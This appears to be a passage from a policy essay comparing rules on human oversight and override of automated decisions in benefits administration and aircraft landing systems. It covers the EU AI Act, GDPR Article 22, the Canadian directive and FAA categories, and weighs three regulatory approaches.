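The AI Act requires a system to stop in a safe state when someone presses its stop button. This is easy for software that assesses benefit claims, because a claim can wait for an official. The nearest equivalent for a landing system is a go-around, which in Munich was no longer available after touchdown. A rule for landing systems should therefore specify what the crew can do at each stage of the landing and require the manual to explain it.

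Requiring a human to make the final decision goes further than letting someone override the algorithm. If the official does nothing, no decision takes effect, as under Billings's management by consent. This protects claimants from decisions made by a machine alone, but a delay can hurt someone who needs the money for rent. The New Zealand insurer's plan would avoid most of that harm but would result in some wrong payments.

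The rules also differ on decisions that involve a human. The Canadian directive still covers software that only advises an official. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when human involvement is meaningful, so the person affected does not have the article's specific right to demand human intervention. The Canadian approach is better, because the experiments on AI advice show that software can heavily influence a decision without making it.

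### How each view would change the rules

People who would trust a proven system within its limits would focus on the missing performance standards. They would publish the standard that regulators applied to emergency autoland. For decisions about benefits, they would replace Canada's fixed requirement for a human decision with a maximum error rate, and let the software decide alone if it met the limit and officials did not. But an average error rate can hide a group of claimants for whom the software is much less accurate, so the limit would have to apply to each large group separately.

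Those who want the pilot to stay in command would keep decisions with human overseers and require deployers to give them enough time and information, and to protect them from punishment for reasonable disagreement. An override is of little use to a caseworker who has two minutes for each file and is reprimanded for disagreeing with the software too often. In the cockpit, they would allow the FAA's autonomous category only for tasks such as metering fuel, where the pilot keeps control of the result. These rules would prevent a lot of token oversight, but they would also rule out landing systems that lock the pilot out, even if such systems eventually proved safer.

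People who do not count on a human monitor would put the burden of proof on the manufacturer or agency. It could not treat human oversight as a safeguard until it had measured how many serious errors the overseers catch and how many good decisions they spoil. Without these figures, it would have to show that the system was safe enough with nobody watching. Green proposes this burden of proof, which fits best with the approach to dividing work in Zerilli and colleagues' six principles. Meeting the requirement would be expensive for landing systems but cheap for benefits software, and legislators could add it before the AI Act's duties take effect in December 2027.
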